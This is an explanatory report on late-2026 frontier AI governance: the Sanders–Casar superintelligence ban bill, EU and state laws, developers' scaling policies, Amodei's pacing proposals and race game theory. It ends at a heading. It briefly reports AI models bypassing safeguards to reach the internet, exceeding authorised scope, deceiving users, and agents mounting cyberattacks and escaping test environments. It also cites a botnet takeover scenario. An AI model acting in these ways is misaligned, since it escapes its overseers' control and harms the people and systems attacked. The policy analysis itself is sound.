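The most far-reaching American proposal combines a licence with a pause and a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 in a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

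The Sanders bill would start by immediately pausing work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would cover the next model from every leading company and many smaller ones. It would not necessarily remove today's chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

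The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so the president would have a lot of control over its length. A president who liked the pause could extend it by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked it, as Donald Trump surely would, could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and publishing undemanding rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, under rules written with advice from a scientific board. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

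Under the bill, artificial superintelligence could never get approval. The bill defines it as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* explains that such destruction or disempowerment includes overthrowing the federal government.

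The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, tightened the first definition within three weeks. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models already match people on a broad range of tests, so that wording might have banned products on sale at the time. The revised wording, which uses "exceed" and "most", sets a higher threshold but leaves the department to decide what counts as a domain and which humans to compare the system with.

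The bill also covers what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Accounts differ on what would happen to a model that had them. Roll Call reports a ban, Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and according to the sponsors' release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Current models sometimes deceive their users, so a strict ban on deception would make many of them illegal, while supervised removal would give companies a chance to fix them.

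People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets, or face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which is forced and permanent dissolution. These penalties would probably deter a large American company, which has a great deal to lose. They would do less to deter developers abroad, so the bill also directs the government to pursue international agreements and export controls.

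The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

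The odds have since improved a little. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for the same pause, department and ban. Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But ending debate in the Senate normally takes sixty votes, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

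Voters did not clearly ask for licensing either. About 33 restrictive local measures on data centres passed in the midterms, but Landes attributes this mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who voted for these measures may have no opinion about superintelligence.

### Rules that stop short of licensing

Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, rejects mandatory licensing. It set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the federal government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

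The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. The Sanders bill uses the same threshold, but crossing it would trigger a halt instead of these duties.

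California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, so the law covers some dangers that arise before release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Like these two laws, Illinois's SB 315 does not require developers to get a license.

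| Rule | Whom it covers | Can officials block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers who volunteer | No |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Not by withholding approval, but they can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | No |
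| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill (not law) | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Yes, and they can stop development |

The European Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to a licence, but the developer doesn't have to get permission first. Instead, the Commission has to notice a problem and justify acting, and the model may already be in use by then. This is a reasonable way to handle most harms without delaying useful products, but it is a poor defence against a system that could do irreversible damage in its first weeks or before its release.

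### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

Economists have long suspected that licences protect the firms that already hold them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938. Many people suspected Altman of wanting the same protection when he asked for licences in 2023.

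His later record does not fit that story well. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework that would copy the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would probably not have dropped the idea once it was a market leader. But the new plan would replace many state rules with a single set that OpenAI itself proposed, so capture is a danger for weak regulation as well as for licensing.

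The airline example is also a weaker argument against licensing than it seems, because the board decided whether the market needed another airline, and a safety regulator should not decide that. Training a frontier model already costs so much that application fees would hardly matter, but a year's wait could ruin a start-up while doing little harm to Google. A law could reduce this problem by setting deadlines for decisions and offering small firms free government testing.

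Anyone worried mainly about extinction might even welcome fewer developers, because a regulator can watch three companies more closely than thirty. But those three would hold a great deal of power. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "horizontal misalignment" for this kind of tension, where a rule that serves one public value works against another. The paper examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that the conflicts become harder to avoid as a proposal becomes more concrete.

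### Could a regulator do the job?

Guha and colleagues also doubt that government has the technical means and the staff to carry out such plans. Aviation regulation gives some support to this worry. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA officials did. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face an even wider gap in knowledge and would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the civil service.

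Governments already have some of the expertise they would need. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and OpenAI's framework would strengthen the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside testers could do more of the testing if the regulator, rather than the developer, chose and paid them. Refusing a licence also takes less expertise than granting one, because an official who cannot tell whether a model is safe can refuse. But if officials can never tell, the licensing requirement is effectively a ban, and Congress should debate it as a ban.

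### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, study and modify them. Universities and small companies can then work with capable AI without paying a large company, and outsiders can check developers' claims. Strict licensing could end this practice. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The Sanders pause would stop work on a new model trained with that much computation.

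A regulator cannot take back a published model. Withdrawing the licence would stop a developer such as Meta from distributing the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it and remove its safeguards. Conditions such as monitoring are also hard to enforce when nobody knows who is running the model. The regulator would therefore have to assess the most dangerous modified version anyone might make, and do so correctly before release. Most open models are far smaller than frontier models, so a high licensing threshold would exempt them. For the few above it, delaying publication until developers have better defences seems easier to justify than a permanent ban.

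### Definitions that miss the danger

A licensing law can also fail by covering the wrong systems. Guha and colleagues use the term "vertical misalignment" for a mismatch between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly argued, when he vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

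Dropping the size threshold makes licensing too broad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines artificial intelligence to include any artificial system that learns from experience and improves when given data. An ordinary spam filter meets that definition. The definition may be harmless for general use, but a regulator who had to license everything it covered would have little time for frontier models.

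The Sanders bill doesn't rely on size alone, but both halves of its definition are hard to apply. A system could meet the first half by exceeding people at most intellectual tasks and still be fairly safe, if it only answered questions and took no actions of its own. A much narrower system that excelled at designing viruses could be far more dangerous. The second half would cover that system if it could destroy humanity, but nobody can safely test whether it could. Officials might therefore discover a prohibited system only after a company had built it. The bill seems to allow for this, since the department's duties include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

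Precursors are the best available answer, because testers can look for them in weaker systems. The July agents had already shown one item on the sponsors' list, unauthorised cyberattacks. Rules outside AI can also help with some harms, as Guha and colleagues suggest. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen every order for dangerous sequences, which would make a biological weapon harder to build whichever model had designed it. Screening would help much less against a system its makers could no longer control, so the case for a licence before training rests mainly on that danger.

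## Developers' own thresholds and proposals to slow the frontier

Without a licensing law, American developers mostly set their own limits. Since 2023, these have usually been conditional commitments. A developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. The developer promises to go no further with a model that has the ability until certain safeguards are in place.

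A promise to stop when dangerous abilities appear lets people who disagree about the risk agree on a policy. Someone who thinks those abilities are decades away can readily make that promise. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause related work and notify the other developers, who would pause too. They would resume only once they had adequate precautions.

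A developer's promise to follow its own thresholds becomes hard to keep just when it starts to apply, and a company that made the promise alone can withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of labs that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic would pause training if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were in place, and would resume once they were.

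Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, tied safeguards to thresholds for particular abilities, including helping with weapons of mass destruction and automating AI research. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed one of these thresholds without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

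The policy led Anthropic to apply the Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make such weapons. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unless a few months counts as a significant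 lead, the remaining promise to pause will rarely apply.

Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, so state law does not fill the gap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for regulators and another for themselves if necessary.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which since 2025 has had two main levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development of Critical models until it had specified those safeguards.

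On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

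The threshold led to a short partial stop and a restricted release within four weeks. If the safeguards were good enough, the conditional commitment worked as intended. The problem is that OpenAI itself decided they were good enough, when it had a finished product waiting for release.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and got unauthorised access to the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The September pause was apparently a bigger step than the one in August, and an accident prompted it rather than a planned test.

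### The letter and the first essay

Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, a government could delay only the strongest systems.

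The idea first gained support inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because they were asking for the ability to slow down, people who disagreed about whether to use it yet could all sign.

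Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown a kind of misalignment that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

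His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

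Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. OpenAI soon matched that commitment.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when an earlier open letter called for one. Models then had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do misbehave, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good explanation of what the time would be for, but it does not show that a year or two would be enough.

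### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, summarises the five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
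2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.
4. A new and much more capable model has to wait before it can help build its successors.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

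The second principle is close to the Sanders–Casar bill's system of licensing by a regulator, but does not include the bill's ban on superintelligence. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the rules.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit the use of AI in AI research without banning it. Companies already use AI for much of their research, so a law can hardly forbid it altogether. But Amodei thinks that full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, may soon be possible and that no company should do it. Under his proposal, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to make future frontier models more capable for the first 60 to 90 days. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could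 lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei calls it an experiment and has said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The effect depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it would make research *s* times as fast as its predecessor does. During a wait of *W* days, researchers can keep using the predecessor, and they get through what would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model. The wait therefore costs them

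*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model would double the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it delays the research by 7 days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 45. If the model would increase the speed by only a tenth, the delays are about one day and eight days. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a larger effect as AI takes over more of the work.

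The wait also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next, so "speed limit" is a fair name. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most about four to six generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26, far more than any company produces now.

A developer could get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" alone, so the agency would need to measure the total gain since the last model that completed its wait. Waiting also has limits. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the risks of automating AI research itself from the risks of the rapid advances that result. A wait slows the advances and gives people time to examine the new model, but they may still not understand the research the model does afterwards.

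### Capability thresholds instead of compute caps

Compute thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's fifth principle, which limits capability itself. He proposes no specific thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. That is defensible in an outline, but whether the law delayed anything would depend on where the thresholds were set.

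To apply a capability threshold to an unfinished model, a regulator would have to test the model partway through training or predict its abilities from smaller models, and both are hard.

OpenAI suggested a partial solution on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In a post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, it proposed perplexity as a common yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then

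perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave the right words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it chose evenly among four words each time. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

Engineers can track perplexity throughout training, which makes it convenient for a rule. However, companies' numbers would be comparable only if they used the same text and counted words in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor predictor of what a model will do. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a regulator who relied on perplexity alone could miss the most dangerous change.

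OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). This is a sensible starting point, because the other safeguards are hard to trust if nobody can tell what a model is doing.

### What the companies have agreed to, and what OpenAI wants from Congress

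On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the displeasure of Trump, who opposes slowing down.

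OpenAI's views on legislation have shifted during the year. In June it wanted mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, but did not want the evaluators to be able to approve or block releases, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. On 9 September it called on Congress, without naming a bill, to set mandatory safety requirements based on capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). It also wanted to define the conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development of systems that developers could not adequately protect.

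The November post proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, with proof of sufficient safeguards required before each new threshold. Diario TI notes that the post relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role. Altman and Amodei now both support thresholds, but only Amodei's proposal clearly gives a public authority the power to enforce them.

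### Promises and actions

| Commitment | What had happened by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic would pause training if safeguards were not ready (2023) | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access (September 2026) | Evaluators got in, but without the full access promised |
| Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining from November to January | The delay is under way, and Anthropic may extend it |
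| Anthropic would keep new frontier models out of capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic announced this on 30 November, as an experiment |
| OpenAI would pause training of its most capable models (September 2026) | It did, and has since rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement |
| Every frontier company would wait 60 to 90 days | No law requires it, and Anthropic has not adopted it alone |

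Anthropic's most concrete step is the delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that the company is using the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company has postponed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

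Outsiders can't check when the delay started or ended, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint, but adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did delay something. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay, so customers weren't kept waiting for its newest products.

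Six weeks is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even a complete six-week stop would leave 46 weeks of work in the year, equal to about 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from publication for commercial reasons, so others can't easily check the estimate.

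### Whether slowing down is enough

Representative Casar answered the November essay by repeating that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour doesn't help much if the driver has no idea where the edge is.

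He also calculates that if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point of no return, and all progress stops during each wait, the 14-day waits Anthropic has adopted would add up to 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. Amodei thinks a year or so would make a large difference, so the proposed law could at best achieve the low end of his aim, and Anthropic's rule would fall short of it.

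Other critics doubt that anyone could use the time well enough to decide whether to approve the next model. According to Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a regulator might give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

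Amodei answers that the risk depends on how carefully developers build the systems, and he believes they can make it very small. He regards a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out that it was not. This is the most important gap in the case for pacing. Extra time lowers the risk of extinction if alignment research can succeed in that time and developers can tell when it has not. Otherwise, pacing mainly postpones the danger. That still has some value, since people would live longer and might use the time to agree on something stricter, but much less than Amodei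 hopes for.

### Companies writing their own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator admitted voluntarily by a company has no such power. Karpf also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so a good evaluator on a much lower salary would eventually apply for one.

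The November essay partly answers him. Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants the law to require evaluators and let regulators block models. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay, says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. That industry draft, from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei promises to make the stronger law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that somebody draft that law and ask whether Anthropic supports it, which would test the promise.

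The suspicion predates the essays. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause, a blogger objected in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause would suit the company because its billions in revenue would keep coming in. That may well be true, and it is a good reason why someone other than the current leaders should set the terms, though it does not show that a pause would be bad for everyone else.

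### Losing the lead

The opposite criticism is that a careful company or country just lets someone else win. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September plan, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times treated the same plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Competition is also why Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay no matter what its rivals do.

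Amodei would combine pacing with tighter export controls on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, since Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American companies' methods.

How much developers can slow down depends on their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A single 90-day wait would use up at most a quarter to a half of that lead, but every major new model would bring another wait. Unless Chinese developers also slowed down, the whole lead could be gone within a few generations.

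## Coordination between states: the race, shared institutions and deterrence

A country that slows its own AI companies gives up some of its lead. If its rivals slow down by the same amount, it gives up very little, so an agreement between states could appeal even to governments that would never slow down alone. But each government might do better still by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

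### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

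The result depends on two more numbers. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other, µ, is the range over which capability varies. When µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

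*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as *n* rises because a team with many rivals will probably not win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. The advantage of getting slightly further ahead stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

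| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger here, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. A leader can therefore be careful without being overtaken only if it is well ahead or on good terms with its closest rival.

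If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

The finding about knowledge may not count against openness between states that can make agreements, because nobody in the model can make one. Such states need to know whether the other side is keeping its agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

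The model also makes the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything and that precautions always slow a developer down, although reliable systems may also attract more customers. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model in which careless developers are also faster, assigns the risk only to the developer who ignores safety. That is reasonable for a company whose product might fail, but not for extinction, where nearly all the victims would have had no part in the decision.

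Racing also does damage that these formulas leave out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing shortens the time for alignment research, draws money away from it and encourages secrecy, so the public hears less about the danger. The paper cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 programmes working on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably could not keep up with the leading American and Chinese companies today.

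### A race between two states

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what an agreement would have to change. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If either races, everyone may die, which is worth 0. If everyone survives, a state that raced alone gets 100 and the state that held back gets 20. If both raced and everyone survives, each gets 50. Each state's expected payoff from a race is the amount it gets if everyone survives, multiplied by the chance of survival.

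| Extinction risk if anyone races | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

At a risk of 10 percent, each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (90 rather than 60) or races (45 rather than 18). Both therefore race and get 45 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

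Above a 40 percent risk, racing alone is worth less than 60, so neither state gains by breaking a deal to hold back. But racing together is also stable. A state that stops while the other continues has an expected payoff of 20 times the chance of survival instead of 50 times, and no one is safer, because the example assumes that one racer creates the same risk as two. If a second racer increased the risk, a state could gain by dropping out alone, but only if the risk from two racers were much higher than from one. With a 10 percent risk from one racer, the risk from two would have to exceed 64 percent.

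When the risk is above 40 percent, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other state is to hold back. At a risk of 50 percent, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than 60 percent. At a risk of 80 percent, a 13 percent chance is enough. For both to hold back, both governments must also believe the risk is high. If one puts it at 50 percent and the other at 10 percent, the less worried government will race, and the more worried one then does better by racing too.

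Advocates of racing usually assume something like the 10 percent row. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing follows from how these advocates rank the outcomes, but reject the ranking. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

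The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If racing alone were worth 66 times the chance of survival instead of 100, holding back together would be stable even at a risk of 10 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, and a government that believes it is ahead will tend to make a high estimate. The example also treats the two states as equals, although a state that is well behind has more to gain from mutual restraint than the leader does.

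### Getting governments to agree about the danger

Most proposals for international AI institutions can be understood as attempts to change one of these numbers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) sets out four institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews a much larger literature and sorts the proposals by seven functions, from building scientific consensus to sharing the benefits of AI.

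A scientific body would try to bring governments' estimates of the risk closer together. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so they cannot easily dismiss it. Ho and colleagues propose a similar Commission on Frontier AI.

Such a commission would need independent experts, evidence from inside the companies and a much faster timetable. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, by which time any AI model it discussed would be obsolete. Climate scientists also work from public measurements, while AI companies keep much of the best evidence private. A commission could still report useful findings, such as how often agents leave their test environments.

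States that agree about a danger also do not necessarily agree to act on it. The world emits far more carbon dioxide than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. In the two-state example, the governments would still race even if they agreed that the risk was 10 percent.

### Inspection and certification

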